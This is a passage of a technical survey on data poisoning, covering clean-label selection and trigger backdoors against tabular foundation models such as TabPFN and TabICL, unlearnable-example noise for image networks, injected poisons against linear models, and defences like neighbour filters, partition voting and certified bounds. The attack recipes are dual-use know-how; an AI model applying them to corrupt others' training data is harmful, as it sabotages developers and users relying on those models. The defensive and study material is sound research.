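A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. The user gives it labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to classify. The model uses the context to predict their classes without changing its weights, so an attacker who controls some of the context can influence the predictions. Alparslan cites reports that these models match or exceed tree ensembles on small and medium-sized tables.

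Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with XGBoost, on two datasets of network traffic. The models had to tell attacks from benign traffic using 2,000 labelled rows. In the clean-label test, the attacker could not change any row and could only choose which genuine rows to include. The attacker ranked each row xᵢ by its distance to the nearest row of the other class,

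dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all rows j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ,

and filled up to 20% of the 2,000 places with the rows that had the smallest distances, taking equal numbers from each class. The remaining rows were a random sample. XGBoost trained on the same selected rows, so this part of the experiment treats all three models alike.

The selection did not systematically reduce accuracy. On one dataset, as the share of selected rows rose from 0% to 20%, accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5, from 99.8% to 99.7% for TabICL and from 99.6% to 99.5% for XGBoost. These changes are within the variation between the five trials. Accuracy on the 10% of test rows closest to the other class did not steadily decline either.

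The result is weak evidence about other ways of choosing rows, as Nassiri and colleagues acknowledge. Correctly labelled rows near the boundary can help a model locate it, and taking equal numbers from both classes avoids pushing it to one side. Both tasks were also easy enough for all three models to exceed 99% accuracy, so a weak attack's effect would be hard to see. The researchers calculated the distances before rescaling the features, so columns with large ranges may have dominated the ranking, and some of the chosen rows may not have been close to the boundary in the rescaled data that the models received. The test measured overall accuracy, and an attacker who chose rows to affect one prediction might do better.

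The same study includes a much stronger backdoor that is not clean-label. The attacker sets a few features to 10 standard deviations above their average in some context rows and labels those rows benign. With 10 such rows among 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of attacks carrying the trigger as benign on one dataset and 100% on the other, and TabICL misclassified more than 99% on both. Alparslan's attack on the newer TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 also relies on a wrongly labelled row.

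This backdoor never succeeded against XGBoost at any poisoning budget, but that doesn't show XGBoost is robust, because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on the clean version of the rows, without the trigger. In *CatBack*, XGBoost was trained on relabelled rows with a trigger, and the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

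## Attacks that lower accuracy in general

Adding correctly labelled examples barely raises the overall error of a learner that fits all its data, because it still fits the original examples. An attacker who alters nearly every training example avoids this limit because almost no originals remain. Such attacks have reduced the accuracy of image networks almost to chance while keeping every label correct and changing pixels by about 8 intensity levels.

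Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples. The poisoner is often the images' owner, who adds a faint pattern to each photograph before posting it. A company that collects the photographs without permission then cannot train a useful model on them. Owners can alter all of their data, which an outside attacker can rarely do.

### Noise that makes training too easy

Ideally, the attacker would choose the pixel changes that maximise the trained model's loss on clean images. That is a two-level problem like the one in targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch, and it is just as impractical to solve exactly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, describe a simpler objective, called error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues had proposed:

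min over δ, min over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, δᵢ the change to its pixels, ℓ the loss, and f a substitute network with weights θ. Because the noise and the weights both serve to lower the same loss, the attacker can improve them in turn:

1. Start with a substitute network that has random weights.
2. Train it for a few steps on the altered images.
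3. Hold its weights fixed and adjust the pixels of each image to lower the loss further, within the perturbation bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the altered images falls below a chosen threshold.

The noise is meant to bring the model's loss on each image close to zero, which leaves the model little to learn. In logistic regression, for example, noise that raises the predicted probability of an image's correct label from 0.6 to 0.99 reduces the image's effect on the weight update to a fortieth, so the model learns little from the image's actual content.

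Fowl and colleagues alter each training image until a network trained on clean data assigns it to a wrong class, but they keep the correct label. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 94.7% when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, 19.9% on images with error-minimising noise, and 6.3% on images altered by Fowl and colleagues' method. The last figure is below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the network learned to connect real features of one class with the label of another.

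### Patterns that a linear model can read

Yu and colleagues looked for what these methods have in common by separating the noise from the images, giving each piece of noise its image's label, and fitting linear models to the noise alone. A linear model could fit only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 91.5% of the noise from one method and 100% from four others. The noise was almost linearly separable, meaning flat boundaries could sort nearly all of it by class.

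They then tested whether separability is enough for an attack to work. They generated random points in clusters, one cluster per class, enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and added the resulting faint noise to the images. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise, and used no information about the images except their labels. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images was 13.5% accurate. Without the patches, the noise did little harm to networks trained with random crops and flips, so the pattern must also survive augmentation.

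Networks trained on such data learn the pattern. In *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), ResNet-18 networks trained on four unlearnable datasets classified 86% to 100% of unseen images correctly when each image carried the pattern of its own class. When the images carried the pattern of a different class, the networks classified at most 6% correctly.

An attacker can therefore make the noise without a deep network. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used only a linear model. They chose noise so that the model could predict the label from the noise and would get as little evidence as possible from the rest of the image. Making noise for CIFAR-10 took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Five network designs that reached 90% to 94% accuracy when trained on clean data reached only 13% to 20% when trained on data with the noise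 added. The researchers also found that unlearnable data in general makes deep networks behave more like linear models.

### What this implies for linear models and trees

A rough calculation shows how a linear model could rely on such a pattern. Suppose the attacker picks a random plus or minus sign for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, then moves every value 8 steps in the direction of its sign for one class and 8 steps the opposite way for the other. If a linear model's weights have those signs and the size of 0.02 used in the earlier example, the pattern moves the score by 1.93, upwards for one class and downwards for the other. The picture itself contributes much less because it is unrelated to the random signs. If its values typically differ from the average image by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it contributes about 0.02 × 0.25 × √3,072 = 0.28. The model can thus fit the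 training data almost perfectly using the pattern alone. Clean test images lack the pattern, so only the picture's contribution remains, and the model's predictions are no better than guesses.

A linear model trained on the altered images would also give weight to real differences between the classes, so its accuracy might not fall that far. Yu and colleagues trained their linear models on the noise alone, so their results don't show how accurate such a model would be.

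Unlike a linear model, a decision tree compares one value at a time with a threshold. In the same example, values in each class spread over about 64 steps (0.25 × 255) and the pattern shifts them by only 8, so the best threshold on a single value would pick the right class about 55% of the time. A linear model adds up 3,072 of these weak signals, whereas a tree can use only a few on each branch. A faint pattern in photographs should therefore be harder for tree ensembles to learn, although combining many trees would recover some of the signal.

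Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, tested a forest, but on images where noise is easier to isolate. They trained one network to generate noise and another to act as the victim, and adjusted the generator to raise the victim's loss on clean images after each simulated training step. The results for convolutional networks were:

| Images | Pixel limit, in steps of 255 | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images | Guessing |
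|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 77 | 99.3% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Birds and jellyfish | 26 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.3% | 28.8% | 10% |

On the digits, they also trained a random forest of 300 trees and an SVM with a curved boundary on noise made for the network. They report poor accuracy for both, but show it only in a chart. The noise evidently transfers beyond neural networks, although the limit of 77 steps is nearly ten times the usual one. The network's own accuracy didn't drop suddenly until the limit passed about 38 steps. Much of a digit image is also blank, so a tree can detect noise there with one threshold on a background pixel. The test is therefore weak evidence of how faint noise in photographs or in an ordinary table would affect a forest.

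### When some of the data stays clean

Unlearnable examples lose most of their effect on overall accuracy when the victim also has clean data. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a clean half of CIFAR-10 and reached 92.4% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise gave 92.8%, so the altered images barely improved accuracy but did not reduce it. With 90% of the images altered, accuracy was still 85.2%. Liu and colleagues also conclude that altering part of a dataset cannot substantially reduce test accuracy.

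*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) presents a newer method that is an exception. A model trained on only the clean half of the data was 91.2% accurate, and adding the unlearnable half lowered accuracy to 69.7%.

The share of each class that the attacker alters matters more than the share of the whole dataset. When Yu and colleagues altered every image in one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to about 3%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at about 95%. In a face recognition test, they altered all the training images of 50 of the 10,575 people. The model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. People who control all the photographs of themselves in a collection can therefore protect themselves from recognition even if nobody else takes part.

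### What a pretrained network changes

Those tests all used networks trained from scratch. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, applied error-minimising noise to victims that started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They altered all of the CIFAR-10 training images and compared the results with published figures for training from scratch:

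| Victim's training | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.4% | 18.9% |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| Frozen extractor | 93.0% | 85.2% |

Results were similar for a ResNet-18 pretrained without labels on CIFAR-10 itself, at 19.9%, 68.8% and 82.2%. The ImageNet test is more realistic, because the CIFAR-10 pretraining used clean versions of the altered images, which a company scraping protected photographs would not have.

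This order is the reverse of the one for targeted attacks, which succeed most easily against a frozen extractor that the attacker knows. The noise for the frozen victim was made with the victim's own extractor, so not knowing the weights cannot explain the weak result. A likelier explanation is that, with fixed features, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make each picture's features even more typical of its own class. A head trained on these exaggerated features still works on clean images. An attacker who knows the extractor could instead push each picture's features towards a different class, as in Fowl and colleagues' method, so that the correct labels systematically mismatch the features. That would probably do far more damage, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

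*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of noise, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust error-minimising noise uses a substitute model trained to resist altered images, NTGA uses a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train, and autoregressive noise follows fixed rules without a substitute model. The pretrained victim models started from ImageNet weights and kept their earliest layers frozen while the rest trained. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

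| Noise | From scratch | Pretrained, earliest layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.5% | 65.2% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.3% | 50.4% |
| NTGA | 11.8% | 66.8% |
| Autoregressive | 13.9% | 64.1% |
| Shallow Semantic Camouflage | 12.3% | 33.0% |

Pretraining reduced the effect of the noise, but the accuracies in the right-hand column are still far below the 90% or more that similar victim models reached on clean data.

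Accuracy depended on which layers were frozen. With autoregressive noise, freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 79.3% accuracy, while freezing the last two gave 12.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to pretrained early layers responding mainly to the smooth, large-scale structure of natural images, whereas most of the noise is finer detail. In the first two blocks, features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. In a network trained from scratch, the early layers learn to respond to the noise, and its effect grows from layer to layer.

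Noise made for particular pretrained weights worked better, but only when the victim started from those weights. Accuracy then fell to 28% or less, but it stayed at 45% or more when the victim started from other weights. Shallow Semantic Camouflage, the researchers' method, avoids this dependence. While making the noise, it keeps the substitute's early features for each altered image statistically similar to those a pretrained network computes for the clean image. The change then passes through the early layers and affects the later ones, which are still learning.

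*When Priors Backfire* (2026) also finds that pretrained models learn real content from unlearnable examples, and that they resist the protection less as more of the pretraining is removed. Free pretrained networks are widely available, so a scraper can use one to get around the protection.

### A few injected points against a linear model

An attacker who can't alter existing training data may still be able to add to it. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested four leading attacks of this kind on linear SVMs and logistic regression, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacker chose both the inputs and the labels, so these are not clean-label attacks.

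The damage varied widely between datasets. To explain it, the researchers project every example onto the clean model's weight vector w, which gives each one a number w·x, and measure three things:

- **Separation:** the distance between the average of w·x in one class and the average in the other.
- **Spread:** the standard deviation of w·x within the classes.
- **Size:** the difference between the largest and smallest w·x among all the points the attacker may add.

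The table shows the best attack on an SVM for six datasets.

| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (a census table) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
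| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Attacks did less damage when the classes were compact and far apart, and when the permitted poisoning points did not reach far beyond them. The error rate before the attack did not predict the damage well. When the researchers removed the emails closest to the decision boundary, the error before the attack fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33 percentage points. They calculated the ratios only on test points that the clean model classified correctly. This makes the Adult data look better than it should, because the clean model misclassified one in five Adult test points.

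Part of this pattern follows from a short proof. Let L be the clean model's average loss on clean data and ε the number of poisons as a share of the clean data. For the SVM's loss:

1. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error rate is at most its average loss on clean data. Adding ε times its average loss on the poisons can only make this larger.
2. Training chose the poisoned model because it minimises that total. The clean model's total is therefore at least as large.
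3. The clean model's loss on any permitted poison is at most 1 + size, provided its boundary runs through the permitted region.

The poisoned model's error rate is therefore at most L + ε(1 + size). With L = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, this limit is 17% for a size of 4 and 125% for a size of 40. A limit above 100% gives no guarantee. Compact, well-separated classes lower the limit by making L small.

The guarantee also covers attackers who must use correct labels, since they have fewer points to choose from. It can be stronger against them, because step 3 then needs only the clean model's worst loss on a correctly labelled point. If the clean model classifies every such point correctly with a large enough margin, its loss on them is zero and the poisons add nothing to the limit. In spam filtering this improvement may be small, because a clean filter may get a correctly labelled spam message badly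 wrong if it is full of ordinary words.

The high error rates in the table do not carry over so easily to clean-label attacks. Suya and colleagues derived the best attack for a simplified model with one feature, normally distributed within each class. The attack places poisoned points at both ends of the permitted range and labels each as the class that lies towards the other end. A labeller who followed the true boundary would never assign those labels.

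The same is true of the attack by Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*. Earlier attacks on linear models solved a nested problem, retraining the model again and again while adjusting each poison. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by placing poisons where one class is densest and labelling them as another. They measure density at a point x as the average of

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h)

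over known examples xᵢ of the first class, where h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The attacker also builds each poison as a weighted mixture of a few such examples, so only about 15 weights need adjusting for a handwritten digit instead of 784 pixels.

The method did about as much damage as the nested attacks, and sometimes more when the victim penalised large weights only lightly. It took about 9 seconds to make 75 poisons against logistic regression on frogs and ships from CIFAR-10, while the nested method took more than four and a half hours. But a poison in the densest part of a class is a typical member of that class, so an honest labeller would be especially unlikely to give it the false label. A clean-label attacker therefore cannot copy this approach on given features.

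### Injected images that keep their labels

With a frozen extractor, an image can keep its correct label while its features move into another class, so an attacker can try to harm the linear head without false labels. Lu and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the extractor and the training data. Their main method, gradient cancelling, starts from head weights that perform badly and looks for poisons that satisfy

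g_clean + g_poison = 0,

where the two terms are the gradients of the loss on the clean data and the poisons at those weights. Training can settle there because nothing pulls the weights away.

Searching directly over pixels produced strong attacks, but the images were meaningless noise, with values up to 290 times the normal range. When the researchers required valid pixel values and a resemblance to the original photographs, most of the effect disappeared. They then split the search into stages:

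1. Find head weights that perform badly.
2. Find feature vectors that would cancel the clean gradient at those weights.
3. For each vector, take the training image with the closest features and adjust its pixels until the features match, with a penalty for departing from the original. The poison keeps that image's label.

Stage 3 is feature collision with an invented feature vector in place of a real target. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on CIFAR-10. Adding 3% means 1,500 poisons, and 100% means one poison for every clean image.

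| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor, 3% | CIFAR-10 extractor, 100% | ImageNet extractor, 3% | ImageNet extractor, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search, no limits | 29.5 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Direct search, with limits | 2.5 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| Staged search | 6.3 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 42.3 |

The 21.5-point accuracy loss with the ImageNet extractor came largely from 181 of the 1,500 poisons, which had abnormally large pixel values. Without them, the loss was 7.2 points. Loosening the penalty in stage 3 raised the accuracy loss with the CIFAR-10 extractor from 6.3 to 14.4 points, but made the noise easy to see.

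Turning features back into believable pictures is the hard step. An attacker who could insert the feature vectors from stage 2 directly would lower accuracy by 36.6 points with 3% poison, and those vectors lay only slightly outside the normal range. This step is easier in a targeted attack because the attacker aims for the features of an existing photograph.

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning from ImageNet is easier to poison than reusing an extractor trained on the same images. But their two extractors also differed in design, with 2,048 features against 512, so the pretraining data may not be the cause. When the abnormal images were removed, the staged attack worked about equally well on both extractors.

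Feature quality may matter more. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships using features from several networks, including a ResNet-18 saved at different points in its training. Better extractors separated the classes more clearly, and the attacks raised the error less. The increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two ratios. Their attacker could choose labels and insert feature vectors directly, so an attacker limited to believable, correctly labelled photographs would probably do even less damage.

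## Defences and proven guarantees for each kind of learner

A developer can try to find and delete the poisons, or train in a way that limits the influence of any small group of examples. Filters have stopped most of the attacks researchers tested them on, but they are not guaranteed to stop an attacker who plans around them. Voting methods come with proofs that hold against any poison, although for photographs the proofs cover only a handful of poisons at a time.

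### Filters that compare an image with its neighbours

A collision poison has to lie among images of the target's class in feature space, which makes it detectable. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compute the features of every training image and find its k nearest neighbours. They drop the image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours.

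Suppose an attacker plants two dog photographs whose features match those of a fish, and k is 3. Each poison's neighbours are the other poison and two clean fish, so the majority label is "fish" and the filter drops both poisons. If the attacker plants three, each poison's neighbours are two poisons and one fish, so the majority label is "dog" and the filter keeps all three. In general, m tightly packed poisons pass the filter if m − 1 is at least half of k. The developer can raise k without knowing m, but this helps only while there are enough clean fish to outvote the poisons.

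Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the size of the largest class. They tested only sets of poisons that worked on an undefended network. When the network was fine-tuned end to end, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. With 500 training images, it removed all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, which came in sets of five, and 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack failed, and test accuracy hardly changed.

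The filter did worse when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Copying that class's images until all classes were the same size fixed the problem. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons pass the filter when they outnumber the training images of the target's class. The filter is also weaker if the target belongs to none of the training classes, because no cluster of clean images surrounds the poisons.

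*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) tested filters under those conditions. The victim trained a new head on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, and poisons made up 14% of the dataset, or about 70 images. The paper describes an attacker who only alters existing images, but a class of 50 cannot supply 70 poisons, so the attacker presumably also added new ones.

Their own filter uses more than the last layer. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. The filter records the mean and variance of every channel at each of these layers, and these values form the image's characteristic vector. It also computes one such vector for each class, and drops any image that is closer to another class's vector than to its own class's. The number of poisons matters less here than in a vote among neighbours, because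 if the target is a frog, the frog vector comes only from images labelled "frog", all of which are clean.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four network designs. Without a filter, every attack succeeded. Spectral Signatures is an older filter that removes examples that stand out along the main direction in which features vary.

| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral Signatures | Characteristic vectors |
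|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66% | 55% | 4% |
| Gradient matching | 48% | 66% | 4% |

On average, the new filter left test accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the clean model's. EPIC, a filter that drops images whose gradients are unlike those of other images, stopped every attack on a ResNet-18 but reduced accuracy from 89% to 74% or less. The characteristic vectors worked about as well when the extractor was trained on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar images. They require a pretrained extractor, so they do not help a developer who trains from scratch. All three attacks predate the new filter.

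### Using a few confirmed poisons

A developer who has already caught a couple of poisons can use them to find the rest. The filter in *SAGE*, published in October 2026, needs 22 verified images on CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. An extractor trained on CIFAR-100 compares every other training image x with these 22 and gives it the score

Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ·sim(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(x, j)).

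Here sim is the cosine similarity between features, gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. The filter removes images that score at least 0.5. With 20 clean images and two poisons, an image reaches that score if exp(τ·gap) is at least 10, where the gap is how much more similar it is to the poisons than to the clean images. At a τ of 13, a gap of 0.18 is enough. The paper also gives a τ of 3.5 for what seems to be the same extractor, which would require a gap of 0.66.

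On CIFAR-10, the filter found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set. After filtering, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time. Deep k-NN found only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisons, but no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against it. Many of the poisons it missed may have been harmless, since De Gaspari and colleagues found that poisons that still resemble their own class do not affect the model.

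Filtering probably doesn't account for all of the improvement over undefended networks. At a limit of 8 steps, a filter called Meta-Sift removed about 24 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, and the attack's success fell from 75% to 20%. In the same test, Deep k-NN removed about 205 of the 50,000 images, and accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Removing so few images can hardly explain either drop, so the defended and undefended networks may have been trained differently.

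The filter cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, it found half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials rather than six, a difference that could be chance.

Confirming the first two poisons may be the hard part in practice. The paper cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this type. It also does not test the case where an attacker makes the poisons dissimilar, so that two confirmed ones would reveal little about the others.

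### Partition voting

A certificate is a proof that one prediction would stay the same if an attacker added, removed or altered at most r training examples. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples look like and however they are labelled, so it covers clean-label attacks too.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates for any type of classifier:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using only the example's own content.
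2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Classify a new input by a vote among the k models.

An added example lands in one part and can change only one model's vote. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, changing one vote narrows the gap by at most 2. The prediction is therefore safe against

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

additions or removals, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 15, r is 10, or 9 if the runner-up wins ties. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. An attacker who edits existing photographs can thus alter five of them at most before the guarantee lapses.

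The last column below gives the largest r at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Models | Images per model | One model's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
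| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

With more models, an attacker must change more votes, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes. If the gap between the top two classes is a share g of the votes and each model trains on n of the N examples, the guarantee covers about r = gN/(2n) poisoned examples. For N = 50,000, n = 1,000 and g = 0.4, r is 10. If a learner achieved the same gap with n = 50, r would be 200.

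Partition voting therefore suits learners that need little data. They should also be quick to train, because there may be thousands of them. The 1,200 networks for classifying digits took about 20 seconds each to train, or nearly seven hours in total on one graphics processor. Linear models and small trees would usually take far less time.

The proof behind the median of 9 on CIFAR-10 assumes that every poison changes a model's vote in the worst possible way. Real poisons may have less effect, so ten of them may not change the outcome of the vote. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all the data has no certificate of this kind.

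*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each training example in several models, which gives larger certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The figures above assume the attacker can use the whole poisoning budget against each test image separately. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates the largest number of predictions an attacker can change at once.

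A certificate designed only for clean-label changes can still be weak, even though it has fewer attacks to cover. Levine and Feizi describe one by Weber and colleagues, which limits the total change across all pixels of all training images. On 13,007 images of digits, the largest total it could certify was equivalent to two pixels.

### Nearest neighbours and bagging

A nearest-neighbour classifier already predicts by vote, so it needs no partitions. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) certify its predictions against fewer poisons than half the winning class's lead, much the same limit that Gao and colleagues found. If 700 of 1,000 neighbours vote for one class and 300 for another, the prediction is safe against up to 199 poisons. An altered example counts as one poison here, whereas it can change two votes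 under partition voting.

They tested a variant in which all training examples within a fixed distance of the test image vote. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. With 1,000 poisons among handwritten digits, the variant's certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points higher than that of partition voting and 22.9 points higher than that of bagging. Part of this lead came from certifying test images in groups. When the images in a group have different predicted classes, one poison cannot take a vote from all of those classes, so the attacker has to divide the poisons among them.

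Certificates for bagging depend on each model's random sample being small. If 100 of 60,000 training rows are poisoned and each model trains on 100 rows drawn at random, only about 15% of the models receive a poisoned row. The other 85% vote as they would have without the attack. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of 91.1% on handwritten digits when the attacker may modify, delete or insert 100 training examples.

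A standard random forest cannot have such a certificate, because its resamples are so large that a single poisoned example reaches most of the trees. A forest whose trees were trained on separate parts of the training data would have one, but it would be somewhat less accurate.

### Decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses calculations on ranges to check whether deleting any set of r suspect rows could change a single tree's prediction. These calculations replace retraining the tree once for every possible set, which is impossible because there are too many sets.

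The paper that introduced the tool Antidote gives a small example with 13 training points, each white or black. The tree's only split puts seven white points and two black ones on the left. If an attacker had planted up to two of the 13, removing them would leave the same split among the best, whichever points they were. The share of white points on the left would then be between 5/7 and 1, so the tree would still predict white there. On larger trees, Antidote tracks such ranges along the path that a test example follows.

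"Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees" presents a tool that tries to prove that a given number of poisoned training examples could not have changed a tree's prediction. The paper tests it on 100 images of the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. For a tree with two levels of splits, which was 97.6% accurate, the tool proved that 64 poisoned training images could not have changed the prediction on 38 of the 100 test images. For one test image, the proof held for up to 192 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the training set. The tool handles only single trees, which had at most four levels in these tests, not random forests or boosted trees.

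The other 62 images may still be safe, because Antidote can fail to find a proof when it loses too much precision, runs out of memory or reaches its one-hour time limit. On a black-and-white version of the digits, with three-level trees and 64 poisons, a coarse way of tracking the ranges certified 15 images and a finer one certified 52. The trees and the attacker were the same in both cases, so the 37 extra images were already safe when the coarse method failed to certify them.

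### Bounds for linear classifiers

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, November 2025) is the most direct recent work on linear models, but it covers an attacker who changes only labels. A clean-label attacker changes features and leaves labels alone, so the results do not measure how many clean-label poisons a linear model can withstand.

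The researchers ask how few labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the target the wanted class. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They therefore calculate two bounds:

- **Upper bound:** Add many copies of the target with the wanted label, train a linear model, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing those labels is enough.
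- **Lower bound:** Divide the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part, and add up the results.

The two bounds are often far apart. For film-review sentences represented by 768 features from a language model, the lower bound averaged 0 labels and the upper bound 1,142, out of 6,920. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. One likely reason is that a linear model can usually fit any labels when a part has fewer examples than features, so that part adds nothing to the total.

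A lower bound of zero means only that this method cannot rule out an attack that succeeds without changing anything. The upper bound does not guarantee a successful attack, because the victim's training may choose a different classifier that fits the labels about as well. When the researchers changed the labels behind the upper bound and retrained, the model gave the target the attacker's chosen class between 17% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

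A developer who wants a guarantee against clean-label poisons for a linear model can use partition voting with linear models as the voters.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general limit on what any defence can achieve. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can reliably predict the right class. The conjecture is that a learner trained on N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisons. Beyond that limit, an attacker who knows the data distribution and can both insert and remove examples could reduce any learner to guessing on that input.

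Suppose two possible data distributions imply different answers for the test input, and the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between them. A learner then needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing about 1% of the examples. The more alike the distributions are, the more data the learner needs and the fewer examples the attacker has to change.

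Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few idealised tasks. In one, a perfect extractor has already grouped the inputs by class, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. With ten classes, n is on the order of 10, so the limit for 50,000 examples is on the order of 5,000 poisons. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each one. With 50,000 distinct inputs, the limit is on the order of one poison.

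If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, because dividing N training examples into parts of n gives a certificate proportional to N/n. Learners that need fewer examples should then give larger certificates, and in experiments they did. With stronger data augmentation, models on CIFAR-10 reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled. Nearest-neighbour voting had tolerated more poisons than partition voting on CIFAR-10, but it used hand-designed features describing the edges in an image. Partition voting did about as well when it used the same features.

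The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. Suya and colleagues caution that it may overstate the threat from availability attacks, since poisons that flip the prediction for one input may not work on another.

### Why a good extractor can help either side

A pretrained extractor lowers n, so by this reasoning it should make a classifier harder to poison. Two experiments support this. Jia and colleagues replaced raw pixels with CLIP features in a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10, which raised its certified accuracy with 500 poisons by 43 percentage points. Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 linear heads on shared features, each with only 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The heads' combined vote was 89% accurate, with a median certificate of 392 label changes.

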